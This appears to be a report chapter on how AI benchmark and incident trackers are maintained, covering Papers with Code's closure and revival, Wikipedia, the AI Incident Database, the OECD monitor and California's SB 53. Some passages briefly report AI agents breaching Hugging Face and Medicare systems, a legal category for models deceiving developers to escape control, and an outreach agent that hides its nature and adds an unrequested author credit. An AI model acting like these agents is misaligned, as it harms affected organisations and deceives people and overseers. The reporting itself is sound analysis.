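For the Medicare case, a reader needs the September news reports for the government's first account and the November documents for what officials knew and when. A maintained entry could combine these on one page, with a source for each date and a record of every change. An editor could keep it current in a few hours a month. News organisations have little reason to pay for this work, because an updated entry seldom makes a new story. As a result, the volunteers who maintain incident databases do much of it.

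## Records kept by volunteers and communities: Papers with Code, Wikipedia and the AI Incident Database

Volunteers also helped build Papers with Code, a free website that was one of the largest public collections of AI benchmark results. Contributors linked machine learning papers to the code behind them and the scores reported in them. Meta owned the site from December 2019 and closed it in July 2025.

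### How Papers with Code collected results

Robert Stojnic and Ross Taylor launched Papers with Code in July 2018, according to *Papers with Code, retired* (2026), a short history by Codesota, a website that hopes to replace Papers with Code. Entrepreneur First, which backed their company, describes Stojnic as one of Wikipedia's early core developers. Like Wikipedia, Papers with Code was open to contributions, and researchers submitted code and results for their own papers. Software gathered part of the content.

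Each leaderboard ranked results for one combination of task, dataset and metric. For example, a leaderboard might rank models by their precision in finding objects in a standard set of labelled photographs. A researcher with a new method could submit the paper, a link to the code and the reported score, which the site then ranked among earlier scores. Other researchers could see the best published result and open the code behind it. Before the site existed, they often had to search for code by guessing keywords.

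The site grew quickly, especially in its first two years.

| Date | Papers with code | Leaderboards |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | Over 8,500 | Over 500 |
| December 2019, when Facebook bought the site | Over 18,000 | 1,500 |
| July 2025, when Meta closed it | 79,817 | 9,327 |

The first row comes from Synced's *Papers With Code Adds State-of-the-Art Features* (2019). The second comes from the education company Coursera, which cites a blog post by Stojnic, and the third comes from Codesota. These counts depend on what is counted. A surviving copy of the data has about 300,000 links between papers and code, a number that is probably so high because many papers had several links.

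### What unchecked scores can hide

According to Coursera, Papers with Code had no central editorial team. Contributors mostly copied scores from papers, so the leaderboards largely contained self-reported results. Coursera also notes that dataset names and task definitions varied between papers, so even accurately copied scores could look comparable when they weren't. Codesota calls the site's later tables unreliable, though it has an interest in saying so.

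A leaderboard also exaggerates the best result when scores contain random error. Suppose that n methods are equally good and that their reported scores vary around the true value with a standard deviation of σ. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, the expected top score is

true score + c(n) × σ,

where c(n) is about 1.5 for 10 methods, 2.2 for 50 and 2.5 for 100. With 50 methods and a standard deviation of half a point, the record would be about 1.1 points too high. As more researchers submitted results, the record would keep rising even if no method had improved.

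Linked code made such errors easier to find, because a sceptical reader could rerun the method. Facebook AI's *New code completeness checklist and reproducibility updates* (2020) describes how the Papers with Code team also tried to improve the code itself, with a checklist for judging whether a release was complete. NeurIPS made the checklist part of its official submission process that year. The share of accepted NeurIPS papers with code had already risen from about 50% to 75% the year before, so the checklist cannot have caused that increase.

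A large company could have afforded to check more of the scores. If each leaderboard received one important new result a year and checking its source took 20 minutes, the work would take about 3,100 hours a year, roughly two full-time jobs. Rerunning the experiments would cost far more. Codesota says it publishes no score without a source and reruns results where it can, but it started with only a few subjects, such as software that reads text from images.

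### Purchase, neglect and closure

Facebook, now Meta, bought the company behind the site in December 2019. Stojnic announced the sale in a blog post, which International Business Times quotes. He promised that Papers with Code would stay neutral, open and free, and said the team was committed to its independence. Facebook did not disclose the price, and one estimate of about $40 million was little more than a guess based on what Facebook had reportedly paid for most of another British start-up.

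The site kept growing under its new owner, and in October 2020 arXiv's paper pages began linking to the site's code. AI Business' *Meta’s Galactica AI Criticized as ‘Dangerous’ for Science* reports that the Papers with Code team also developed Galactica, a language model meant to organise scientific knowledge, with Meta's researchers. Experts called its output wrong and dangerous, and Meta withdrew the public version within days. Taylor led the research on Galactica and later worked on Meta's Llama 3 models, which probably left him less time for the website.

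The most direct account of the decline of Papers with Code comes from a commenter on the forum Hacker News who says he handled the purchase for Facebook and then managed the team. He was commenting on *Reviving Papers with Code*, a discussion opened in June 2026 by Niels Rogge of Hugging Face, writing as nielz_r (2026). The commenter wrote that Meta abandoned the original mission and let the community resource "rot". He gave no dates or staff numbers, but his account deserves some weight because he blames the company for neglecting a project he brought into it.

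Codesota writes that Meta kept its promise of neutrality for five and a half years. This fits the manager's account, since an owner can leave the rankings alone and still neglect the site. Stojnic's promise of independence did not oblige Meta to staff the site or give notice before closing it.

Meta closed Papers with Code on 24 July 2025. According to Codesota, users saw error messages and garbled text, and nobody answered their questions on GitHub. The site's address soon redirected to a page of popular papers on Hugging Face. Coursera reports that Hugging Face co-founder Julien Chaumond announced a partnership with Meta the day after the closure.

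Arnaud, who had uploaded datasets to the site, wrote in the forum post *Missing dataset after PapersWithCode migration* that he had received no notice of the closure. He could no longer find his datasets, some of which were for a 2019 research challenge. He found no explanation from Papers with Code or Hugging Face, so he searched for the datasets in other people's discussions.

### What survived

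Much of the data survived because Papers with Code had published it under a licence that let anyone copy and reuse it. The *paperswithcode Archive* on Hugging Face holds files from the end of July 2025, and its datasets include the links between papers and code, the paper abstracts and the evaluation tables. Another copy is on GitHub and was last updated on 8 September 2025, according to Coursera.

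These files preserve the record up to the summer of 2025, but they are a poor replacement for the site. A researcher can still see which method led a leaderboard when it closed, but nobody adds newer results, and readers who spot a wrong score have no shared page where they can correct it. The site's explanations of methods and its linked pages for tasks, datasets and papers are also gone from their old address.

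Users felt the loss most in fields with many competing claims. One commenter in Rogge's discussion complained that everyone in object detection claims the best result, so he had to test the models himself. By then Rogge was using AI agents to rebuild the site.

The open licence protected the data better than the owner's public promise did. Anyone could copy the files without asking Meta, but the web address, the software and regular updates with new results still depended on Meta. A community that wants to keep such a site running needs control of those too, and money to pay for them.

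### How quickly Wikipedia records new models

The non-profit Wikimedia Foundation, which has no competing business in AI models, runs Wikipedia mainly on donations. Volunteers write the articles, and on most pages an editor can publish a change at once without anyone's approval.

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard questions that Bengio and colleagues used to show how quickly their report had aged. Several websites have copied the Wikipedia article about it at different times, so comparing the score tables in those copies with models' release dates can show how promptly the article was updated. In the copies from 2026, the scores come from Scale AI, which created the benchmark with the Center for AI Safety.

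| Model | Release | First appearance in these copies | Days after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | Copy from August 2025 | At most 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | Table dated 18 February | 13 |
| Muse Spark | 8 April 2026 | Table dated 1 May | 23 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | Missing from a copy saved on 23 June | Unknown |

The dates in the table are the ones editors gave for Scale AI's results, so the edits themselves may have come later. Earlier versions of the article may also have included a model sooner. The June copy of Wikipedia's *Humanity's Last Exam* may have been slightly out of date when someone saved it. Even so, the evidence suggests that the article usually recorded the leading companies' models within a few weeks, which is slower than a newsletter but much faster than a yearly report.

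Wikipedia was less up to date on less prominent models. The March and June copies from Wikipedia both list GLM 4.5, with a score of 8.32%, as the only model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Epoch AI's table of model releases dates the much newer GLM-5.2 to 16 June. A reader of the June copy could therefore have mistaken an old model's score for the company's current level.

Both copies also have a second table, for models tested only on questions without images. Its results date from 30 August 2025, so they were nearly ten months old in the June copy. Volunteers had updated the main table several times in the meantime. They choose which tables to edit, and more of them work on the ranking of the most famous models.

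### How Wikipedia's rules affect speed and accuracy

Wikipedia requires published sources for claims that readers may question, and it prefers sources independent of the subject. It also forbids original research, so editors may not add results from benchmarks they ran themselves. Editors can cite a company for simple facts about itself, such as a release date, but should treat its praise of its own products with caution.

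These rules delay updates to the article, because editors must wait for somebody else to publish a score. They also make the scores easier to compare. According to Scale Labs, Scale AI's research site, each model answers all the public questions and estimates its confidence in each answer. A table built from one such leaderboard is more consistent than a list of developers' own results, which may use different harnesses.

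The source has limits that also apply to Wikipedia's table. Meta bought 49% of Scale AI in 2025, so one of the companies in the ranking owns a large part of the firm that tests the models. Scale AI has a private set of questions for detecting models that have learned the public answers, but Scale Labs says it does not currently report results on that set, so editors cannot include them.

Scores can also change without an explanation in the article. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview is listed at 45.90% in the March copy and 46.44% in the June copy, a difference of about 13 answers on 2,500 questions. Scale AI may have repeated the test or corrected some questions, but the two tables don't show which.

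Wikipedia did well at recording doubts about the benchmark. In July 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse suggested that about 30% of the official answers to chemistry and biology questions without images could be wrong. The August copy from Wikipedia already includes this finding. Chemistry, biology and medicine make up 18% of the questions, so errors at that rate would affect at most about 5% of the whole benchmark:

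0.18 × 0.30 = 0.054.

This would lower the highest achievable score to about 95%, a much smaller effect than in FrontierMath. Later copies add that the benchmark's creators had partly confirmed the problem, and the June copy mentions a new version that the creators update regularly.

By November 2026, editors had replaced the old tables with results for HLE-Diamond, a selection of 1,000 questions that the creators released on 22 September. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November, led with 80.2%. The editors noted that they consulted the HLE-Diamond announcement on 11 November, 50 days after the selection came out, so they may have recorded the model quickly but the new test slowly. The 80.2% is not comparable with the top score of 46% in the June copy because the questions differ.

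Wikipedia keeps every earlier version of an article, with the time of each edit, so anyone can trace such a change. But other websites often copy an article and never update it. The August 2025 copy still lists GPT-5 first, at 25.32%.

### How the AI Incident Database turns articles into incidents

Wikipedia works best for events that a good source has already described. The same is true of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI systems have caused or nearly caused harm. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include companies and civil society groups, introduced the database in November 2020. Another non-profit, the Responsible AI Collaborative, now runs it.

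Anyone can submit a published report to the AI Incident Database through an online form, giving its web address, title, authors and date. An editor then checks whether the report describes an actual, alleged or narrowly avoided harm involving an AI system. If the event is new, the editor creates an incident with its own number, a short description, and the names of the alleged developer, the organisation that used the system and those harmed. Otherwise, the editor adds the report to the existing incident.

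For example, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. Many news outlets covered the crash, and the database groups their articles under one incident. Without this grouping, a famous accident would count dozens of times and an obscure one once. Grouping also lets readers compare early and later accounts of an event. Editors still have to decide where one incident ends and another begins, which is difficult when one faulty product harms many people over several months.

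The word "alleged" matters because editors check that a report fits the definition but cannot investigate every case themselves. An incident may rest on one newspaper article, and the company involved may dispute it.

In the 2025 AI Index, Stanford HAI used the database to count 233 incidents in 2024, 56% more than in 2023. Wider press coverage could produce such an increase even if AI caused no more harm. For example, if 1,000 incidents happened in each of two years, and the press reported 15% of them in the first year and 23% in the second, the database could grow from 150 incidents to 230.

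Many harms never become news. A person wrongly refused a benefit may not know that software was used in the decision, and a company may settle a complaint in private. The database probably underrepresents incidents in countries with few technology reporters, as well as near misses that only the developer saw. It also lags when incidents take time to become public. For example, editors could not have added the Medicare breach from press coverage until 97 days after it happened.

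Comparing two databases can sometimes show how much both have missed. If one has a incidents, another has b, and they share m, a simple estimate of the total is

total ≈ a × b / m.

If one database held 200 incidents, the other held 300, and 150 appeared in both, the estimated total would be 400. The two databases together would contain 350, so about 50 would be missing from both. But the formula assumes that the databases find incidents independently. The OECD's automated incident monitor also relies on news, so a comparison with it would mainly estimate how many incidents the press had covered, and would leave out those that had stayed private.

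### A volunteer project that chose to stop

The COVID Tracking Project shows how well volunteers can do with better sources, and how they can end their work in an orderly way. In early March 2020, the US government did not publish a reliable count of how many people it had tested for COVID-19. Robinson Meyer and Alexis Madrigal, two journalists at The Atlantic, gathered the numbers from individual states. They launched the project on 7 March with Jeff Hammerbacher, a data scientist who had started a similar spreadsheet.

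Every day, volunteers collected the numbers of tests, cases, people in hospital and deaths from the 50 states, Washington, D.C., and five territories. One person entered a state's figures and another checked them, and the team kept notes on changes in how the states counted. Hundreds of volunteers took part over the year. Grants and support from The Atlantic paid for staff, who trained volunteers, maintained the software and kept the work going when volunteers were unavailable.

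The Trump and Biden administrations, newspapers and researchers all used the project's figures. By its last day of data collection, 7 March 2021, the project had counted about 28.8 million cases, 515,000 deaths and 364 million tests.

The project's leaders had announced the end on 1 February, 34 days earlier. They argued that compiling national health data was the federal government's job. Federal agencies could get more complete data than volunteers could from public websites, and could require states to meet at least some common standards. By early 2021, the agencies were publishing much better figures than they had a year before. After the last daily update, the team spent about two months documenting its work and preparing an archive.

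The project had an easier task than most AI trackers in one respect, because 56 public authorities published the numbers it needed, usually every day. AI companies do not routinely publish incidents or the abilities of unreleased models. The project's leaders ended it when official agencies were ready to take over, and told users in advance. Meta closed Papers with Code without giving contributors advance notice, and no other site offered the same leaderboards.

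## Trackers run by AI systems

Trackers often fail because nobody has time to maintain them, and AI models can now do much of the reading. Kang, a benchmark specialist, estimated at a 2026 conference that more than ten new AI benchmarks appear each day (AI Engineer, 2026). Even someone who works on benchmarks full-time cannot reliably keep up, and a leaderboard may stop adding new models once its authors move to another project. A program can read papers every night for years, but someone still has to check how often it misreads them.

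### The return of Papers with Code

Niels Rogge, a machine learning engineer at Hugging Face, launched a new version of Papers with Code in mid-May 2026, almost ten months after Meta closed the original. He said on Hacker News that AI agents read the papers and build the leaderboards, and added, "for now I'm the one verifying results."

Anyone can submit a paper, a blog post or a code repository. AI then tags it by task and method, finds the code and extracts the scores. Coding benchmarks also have reports on harnesses, which help readers see when two scores are not comparable.

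*Relaunching PapersWithCode with new features* (2026) reports that the tracker had about 3,000 results a week after the launch. Rogge had started with models in Hugging Face's software library and papers he already knew to be important. At two minutes per result, one person could check them all in about 100 hours.

The site has grown a great deal since, and by August its search engine covered more than 110,000 papers, according to PyTorchKR's *Hugging Face가 Papers with Code 논문 11만 편의 하이브리드 검색을 만든 방법* (2026), a post on a Korean developer forum. Many of these papers may have no scores on the site, but Rogge can't have checked them all, because even a one-minute look at each would take more than 1,800 hours, about a year of full-time work.

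In *How Hugging Face Inference Endpoints, Jobs, and Buckets Power Search* (2026), Rogge writes that he wants both people and AI agents to use the search. An agent may pass on a wrong score without anyone looking at the original paper. Rogge asks for feedback in his launch posts but gives no error rate. In a talk that summer, *How I automate my own job at Hugging Face using agents* (2026), he still described the revival as work in progress.

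Most of the talk was about another of Rogge's projects, a program that reads hundreds of new papers every night and asks their authors to put their models and data on Hugging Face. A second agent handles the replies. Rogge does not tell the authors they are dealing with an agent, because he thinks they might close the request if they knew. He says the messages are the same as the ones he used to write by hand, and that thousands of them have drawn only two negative replies.

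This may do little harm in a request for data, but leaderboard readers need to know whether a person has checked a score. The agents also write documentation for other people's models. In one case an agent listed Rogge as an author although he had not asked it to, so later readers could easily have thought he wrote the text.

Copying a self-reported score carefully also does not make it independent. In October 2026, the AI developer VIDRAFT examined 1,108 entries on 44 official Hugging Face leaderboards, which are separate from Papers with Code. None was marked as verified, according to *Leaderboards de IA en Hugging Face* (Blanco, 2026), an article on a web-hosting company's blog. VIDRAFT's own models lead 11 of these leaderboards. An entry without the mark may still be correct, but on one leaderboard only 0.05 points separated first place from second, so a small error could change the order.

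### How accurately models read tables of results

*A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (Ritzert, 2026) has the best figures on this kind of work. Graph machine learning deals with data about connections, such as the bonds in a molecule. Ritzert's system had collected 27,723 results from 885 peer-reviewed papers by 15 October 2026.

One model reads titles and abstracts and discards papers on other subjects. Another uses the introduction, experiments section and table headings to match tables to datasets. It then extracts the scores for one dataset at a time, and software rejects any that are for the wrong metric or task.

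Ritzert checked the system by hand on ten papers, a small sample. The system was right on 99.2% of the results it extracted (precision) but found only 63.9% of the results it should have found (recall). He had removed rows known to be incompatible before calculating these figures, so the error rate in normal use is probably higher.

Copying numbers from the papers was the easy part of the task. Ritzert ran six models on ten papers and compared their answers in pairs. Apart from one dataset with inconsistent units, the answers differed by more than rounding in only 30 of 16,298 comparisons. He concludes that recent models no longer have the trouble copying numbers that early ones did.

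The models differed more in what they copied. In one table of 26 methods, three of the six models skipped the same nine rows, probably because they treated those rows as minor variants. All the scores they did copy were correct, so checking only those scores would not have revealed the missing rows.

Ritzert's system is designed to reject doubtful results, which keeps precision high but lowers recall. If it misses results at random, a leaderboard will omit the best published result about 36% of the time and show a weaker one at the top.

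Even so, the system found that in 67.1% of the papers analysed, at least one older method had a significantly worse score than another paper had already published for it. Few people would have had the patience to establish this by hand. A weak score for the old method makes the new one look better. Ritzert treats methods with the same name as the same method and does not correct for the large number of comparisons, so the true share may be somewhat lower. The problem was less common for a group of datasets with a hand-maintained leaderboard, where authors could easily look up the best score.

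With two graphics cards, the system reads about 20 papers an hour. At that rate, it would take about two weeks to read the 6,552 papers that ICML accepted in 2026.

### The OECD's incident monitor

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor automatically searches the news every day for cases in which AI caused harm, which it calls incidents, or plausibly could have, which it calls hazards. An OECD expert group develops the monitor with support from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*.

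The articles come from Event Registry, a commercial service that processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. About 1,000 of these events a day relate to AI. A small OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, removes those that seem irrelevant, and a larger one, GPT-4o, sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.

GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o then classify each article separately, and the event gets the most common classification. If two of three articles are classified as describing a hazard, the event is listed as a hazard, even if the models first classified it as an incident. A third OpenAI model, o3-mini, writes a title and summary from three articles in different outlets. It also compares the event with the ten most similar ones already in the monitor to avoid duplicates.

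The OECD gives no error rate for any of these steps. Even a low error rate would matter because real incidents are rare. If 10 of the day's 1,000 events were real incidents or hazards, and the models found all 10 but also wrongly accepted 1% of the other 990, the monitor would add about 20 entries. About half of them would be wrong, even though the models had classified 99% of the events correctly.

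It is unclear how many entries the monitor adds. The OECD's description gives an average of about 10 incidents and hazards a day in one place and 30 in another.

Readers can see which news articles an entry is based on. The OECD warns that it does not independently verify them and that the monitor may contain errors and omissions. The monitor's description includes no procedure for correcting a published entry, though the expert group is developing a way for people to submit incidents.

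The monitor handles late information badly. It adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later ones are likely to become a separate event. The models write the summary when they create the entry. Its entry on the Hugging Face breach dates from 20 July, a day before OpenAI accepted responsibility and 37 days before METR explained what the agents had been trying to do. Under these rules, neither the admission nor the explanation would have reached the summary unless somebody rewrote it.

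A change of method also makes it harder to compare years. Before November 2024, the OECD used older machine learning techniques. According to OECD's *Event Registry data*, these included a score for how negative an article's first five sentences sounded. The OECD is reprocessing its older entries with the new method. Until it finishes, a chart that spans November 2024 combines counts from two methods.

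The OECD has done more to account for growing press coverage. *AI incidents analysis and trends* reports that the number of incidents is rising but their share of all AI-related events in the news is stable. The monitor therefore gives little support to the claim that AI news is increasingly about harm, even though a chart of the raw numbers would suggest it. Another OECD paper, *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, sorts the reports into 14 themes and tracks the share of each. This is a sensible use of the data, because errors that affect all themes at the same rate leave their shares roughly unchanged.

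### A news site with "Reported" and "Confirmed" labels

AIAIAI.FYI is a news site that summarises AI stories from other outlets, often within minutes or hours. The speed and uniform format suggest that the process is mostly automated, but AIAIAI.FYI's *AI safety* page gives no information on who runs the site or what writes the summaries.

Each summary names an outlet and has a label. On 3 December 2026, the label was "Reported" for stories with one source and "Confirmed" for stories with several. The labels quickly show readers how much support a story has, and few newsletters written by people do this so consistently.

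However, the label depends on the number of sources, and a company can count as a source for a story about itself. The site marked a story about a new model from the French company Mistral as "Confirmed", with Mistral's own news page as the first source and two other outlets behind it. Most of the story was Mistral's claims about its product. Outlets that repeat an announcement confirm only that the company made it, not that its claims are true.

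The first dozen stories contained other errors. Under a study of how Claude affects its users' wellbeing, the site listed a story about a different event, a user's bomb threat, as an "earlier update on this story". It also referred to the "British AI Safety Institute" almost 22 months after the institute changed its name, though that mistake may have come from the article it summarised. Neither error is serious, and a dozen stories are too few to estimate an error rate, but an editor with some knowledge of the subject would quickly catch both.

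### Answers to open questions

Answering questions about the news is harder than extracting a score from a table, which is a narrow task with a right answer. In 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC tested AI assistants on news questions in *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity.

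At least one significant problem appeared in 45% of the answers. Serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, appeared in 31%, and major accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated information, in 20%. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing.

These answers date from mid-2025, and the companies have since replaced the models that gave them, so the results are weak evidence about current assistants. However, METR found similar omissions and fabrications when it used a newer model to investigate the Hugging Face breach. Newer models copy numbers almost perfectly, but they still have trouble with completeness and judgement.

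The evidence from forecasting is more favourable. An AI system has won a season of the Metaculus Cup, a tournament in which people also compete. Good forecasting and good tracking both require finding current information and deciding how much weight to give each piece. But a forecaster can get many answers wrong and still win if the others do worse, so the win doesn't show that an AI system could be relied on for the individual scores that readers look up in a tracker.

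### How many errors one checker leaves behind

Suppose that a system adds N entries a week, a share e of them are wrong, and a person checks c entries chosen at random and corrects every error among them. The number of wrong entries left is

e × (N − c).

With 1,000 new entries and 100 checks, this is 900 × e. The first error rate below comes from Ritzert's precision of 99.2%. The last rate is the share of news answers with major accuracy problems. The 5% rate is just a value between them.

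| Error rate | Wrong entries added each week | Corrected | Left each week | Left after a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 8 | 0.8 | 7.2 | 374 |
| 5% | 50 | 5 | 45 | 2,340 |
| 20% | 200 | 20 | 180 | 9,360 |

Checking a tenth of the entries removes only a tenth of the errors, whatever the error rate. A good system can also make the checker careless, because many samples will contain no errors. At an error rate of 0.8%, the chance of finding none in 100 entries is 0.992¹⁰⁰, or about 45%. In almost half of all weeks, the checker would find no errors while about eight wrong entries went onto the site.

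The site decomp.dev tracked volunteers' progress in reconstructing the source code of old video games. According to Tom's Hardware's *Game decompilation hub freezes leaderboard*, its creator froze the public leaderboard after AI tools made the progress figures much easier to raise, arguing that one hobbyist should not have to decide which entries were good enough.

A person can correct many more errors by checking the entries a second model finds most doubtful than by checking entries at random. At the 5% rate there are 50 errors. If the 100 most doubtful entries contain 80% of them, the person corrects 40 and leaves 10, compared with 45 left under random checking.

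Comparing several models' answers is one way to find doubtful entries with little effort. In Ritzert's table of 26 methods, all six models agreed on 17 rows, so a person could have checked only the other nine. This would not catch a mistake that all the models make, so some of the 100 checks should still be random. Random checks also give the tracker an error rate to publish, although measuring a low rate takes several weeks of checks.

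Software can also correct its mistakes in bulk. Wizwand, a rival to Papers with Code, introduced its own tables of best results on 16 December 2025. Eighteen days later, it had reprocessed more than 20,000 papers to improve accuracy and added a way for readers to report errors, according to its changelog (Wizwand, 2026). No team of volunteers could reread that many papers in that time. But reprocessing can introduce new errors, and a tracker's operators will notice them only if they test each version on a set of papers that people have already checked.

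### Several pages with one origin

An error becomes much harder to find when other pages repeat it. Suppose two sources each get a claim wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong 1% of the time. If the second copies the first, both will be wrong 10% of the time, but a reader who sees two sources will probably trust the claim more.

Automated trackers are especially vulnerable to this problem because they often count sources. The OECD's system uses the most common classification among the articles, so a mistaken agency report printed by three outlets counts three times. Rogge's agents create a similar risk when they write model documentation, because another program may later cite that text as a second source alongside the paper it came from.

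Human journalists also copy each other, and a tracker can reduce the problem by recording where each claim started. Five articles based on one press release would then count as one source. Software should be good at much of this work because it can quickly compare wording and dates across thousands of pages. It works less well if the pages do not cite their sources or if AI agents write them under a person's name.

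### Models made by the companies being tracked

The OECD uses OpenAI's models to decide whether an event is an AI incident, and some of those events involve OpenAI. No one has shown that the models are biased in OpenAI's favor, but no error rates have been published, so outsiders can't easily rule this out. A small bias would also be hard to notice among 1,000 events a day.

A tracker can test for such a bias by giving the same events to models from several companies and comparing the results, or by changing the company's name in an article to see whether the classification changes. It can also use open-weight models, which anyone with suitable hardware can run. Ritzert ran open-weight models from Google and OpenAI on his server, so neither company can change or withdraw his copies.

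Rogge replaced Anthropic's Claude with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, in the agent that handles replies. Trackers also follow Z.ai, so the switch did not remove the conflict of interest, but it did show that replacing one company's model with another's can be fairly easy. A tracker that switches models should rerun its older entries, because otherwise a change in its counts may only reflect the new model. A complete rerun of Ritzert's 885 papers takes about three days.

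## From expert report to law: California, and what companies must now disclose

An AI system can read everything companies publish, but making them publish more usually takes a law. In September 2025, California became the first US state with a law on the safety and transparency of frontier models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. SB 53 followed a report the governor had requested from academic experts, so it also gives some evidence of what happens to an expert account when politicians use it.

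### From a veto to a new law

In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to undergo yearly outside audits and be able to shut their models down. He then asked three people to help the state find another approach: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford HAI, Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

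Their working group released a draft in March 2025 and the final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), on 17 June. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September, 15 weeks later.

Bommasani and colleagues set out eight principles but take no position on any bill. Their motto is "trust but verify", which means relying on companies' expertise while requiring them to publish information that others can check. They consider the science of AI too immature to rely on experiments alone, so they also draw on simulations and on the history of the internet, consumer products and energy policy.

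Bommasani and colleagues used the International AI Safety Report partly as a reference work, taking their definition of artificial general intelligence from it. Its chair, Yoshua Bengio, reviewed their draft. The International AI Safety Report contains no recommendations, so it could not have supplied the policy principles.

### Which findings reached the law

The law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), begins with a list of findings. Two praise the working group or cite its report, and five others repeat headings from the report's executive summary, one word for word.

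Bommasani and colleagues wrote in another heading that "whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations, and public-facing information sharing" are key instruments for transparency. SB 53 repeats the sentence but omits "third-party evaluations", and the rest of the law is consistent with that omission.

| What the report recommended | What SB 53 does |
|---|---|
| Companies publish their safety practices and test results | Requires this, with summaries of the results |
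| Outsiders evaluate models, with legal protection for doing so | Requires large developers to describe their use of evaluators, but not to use any |
| Whistleblower protection | Protects mainly staff responsible for the risk of serious incidents |
| Reporting of harmful incidents | Requires this, with a narrow definition |
| More openness about training data and effects on society | Adds nothing, though an older law covers some training data |
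| Thresholds that officials can adapt | Has a state agency recommend changes every year from 2027 |

Lobbying explains some of the gaps. In *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, Winshell (2025) reports that pressure from the technology industry weakened the bill. In a later article, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025), he attributes the narrow whistleblower protections to late amendments.

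### What the case shows about evidence

The copied sentences show that the drafters used the report, but not that it changed anyone's mind. After one veto, the bill's supporters had a reason to quote the governor's own experts. SB 1047 had already contained incident reporting and whistleblower protection, so the report did not introduce these ideas to the legislature. An analysis by the California Legislature also names three advocacy groups as the source of SB 53: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project.

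The report may still have mattered by making parts of a vetoed bill acceptable to the governor. The AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature* calls SB 53 both a weaker sequel to SB 1047 and an attempt to codify the working group's recommendations, and both descriptions seem right. Nobody can say what Newsom would have signed without the report, or separate its influence from the lobbyists' using only one case.

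California returned to the idea of independent evaluators after the agent incidents of 2026. That September, Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI models, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors. He also asked four experts for further proposals. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) describes their proposals, published on 18 November, which would make independent testing compulsory throughout training and use.

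One of the four experts, Gillian Hadfield, had reviewed the 2025 draft. The basic idea had been in the working group's report for 17 months, and the breaches probably did more than any new study to revive it. The new proposals are not law. Wiblin noted in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, in early December, that the legislature would return on 7 December and that the incoming governor had promised to follow through.

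### What SB 53 makes companies disclose

SB 53 applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. It puts extra duties on "large" developers, meaning those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

| Document | Who must provide it | When | Who receives it | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large developers | Reviewed yearly; major changes published within 30 days | Everyone | The text, with any redactions explained |
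| Transparency report on a new model | All covered developers; large ones add summaries of risk assessments | By the day of release | Everyone | The text, with any redactions explained |
| Summary of catastrophic risks from internal use | Large developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | California's Office of Emergency Services | Nothing |
| Report of a critical safety incident | All covered developers | Within 15 days of discovery | Office of Emergency Services | Anonymous combined figures, yearly from 2027 |

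If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police.

Companies still report most of this themselves, but they now face penalties. A large developer that makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, misses a report or ignores its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. That is at most 0.2% of a large developer's yearly revenue, and far less for the leading companies. Only the state's attorney general can sue to impose these fines.

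Outsiders may not be able to tell which models the law covers. If one of Epoch AI's least certain estimates put a model's training compute at 3 × 10²⁶ operations, the true figure could be anywhere from 10²⁵ to 9 × 10²⁷, and the law's threshold is well inside that range.

The definition of a critical safety incident is a bigger problem. Most of its categories require death, injury or catastrophic harm, and the law defines catastrophic harm as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if this greatly raises the risk of a catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not apply to OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face.

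A wider definition could have brought an earlier report in the Medicare case. OpenAI reported that breach at least 29 days after recording it. A 15-day limit would have required a report at least 14 days sooner. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* describes the experts' proposed limit of 48 hours, which would have required a report at least 27 days sooner. Neither limit would have sped up the discovery, and a report to California does not warn the victim.

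The public would learn about incidents much later and in less detail. The yearly report on incidents will not identify the models involved (CalMatters, 2026). If the Office of Emergency Services reviews an incident just after one report comes out, the public may wait a year for an anonymous entry. Legislators can use such totals to see whether incidents are becoming more common, but a company can't use them to avoid a dangerous product.

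*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer also worked on the 2025 report, describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later laws. By that standard the law's design is useful, because officials will regularly receive information on internal use that no public tracker has. It is less clear whether they have enough staff to make sense of it.

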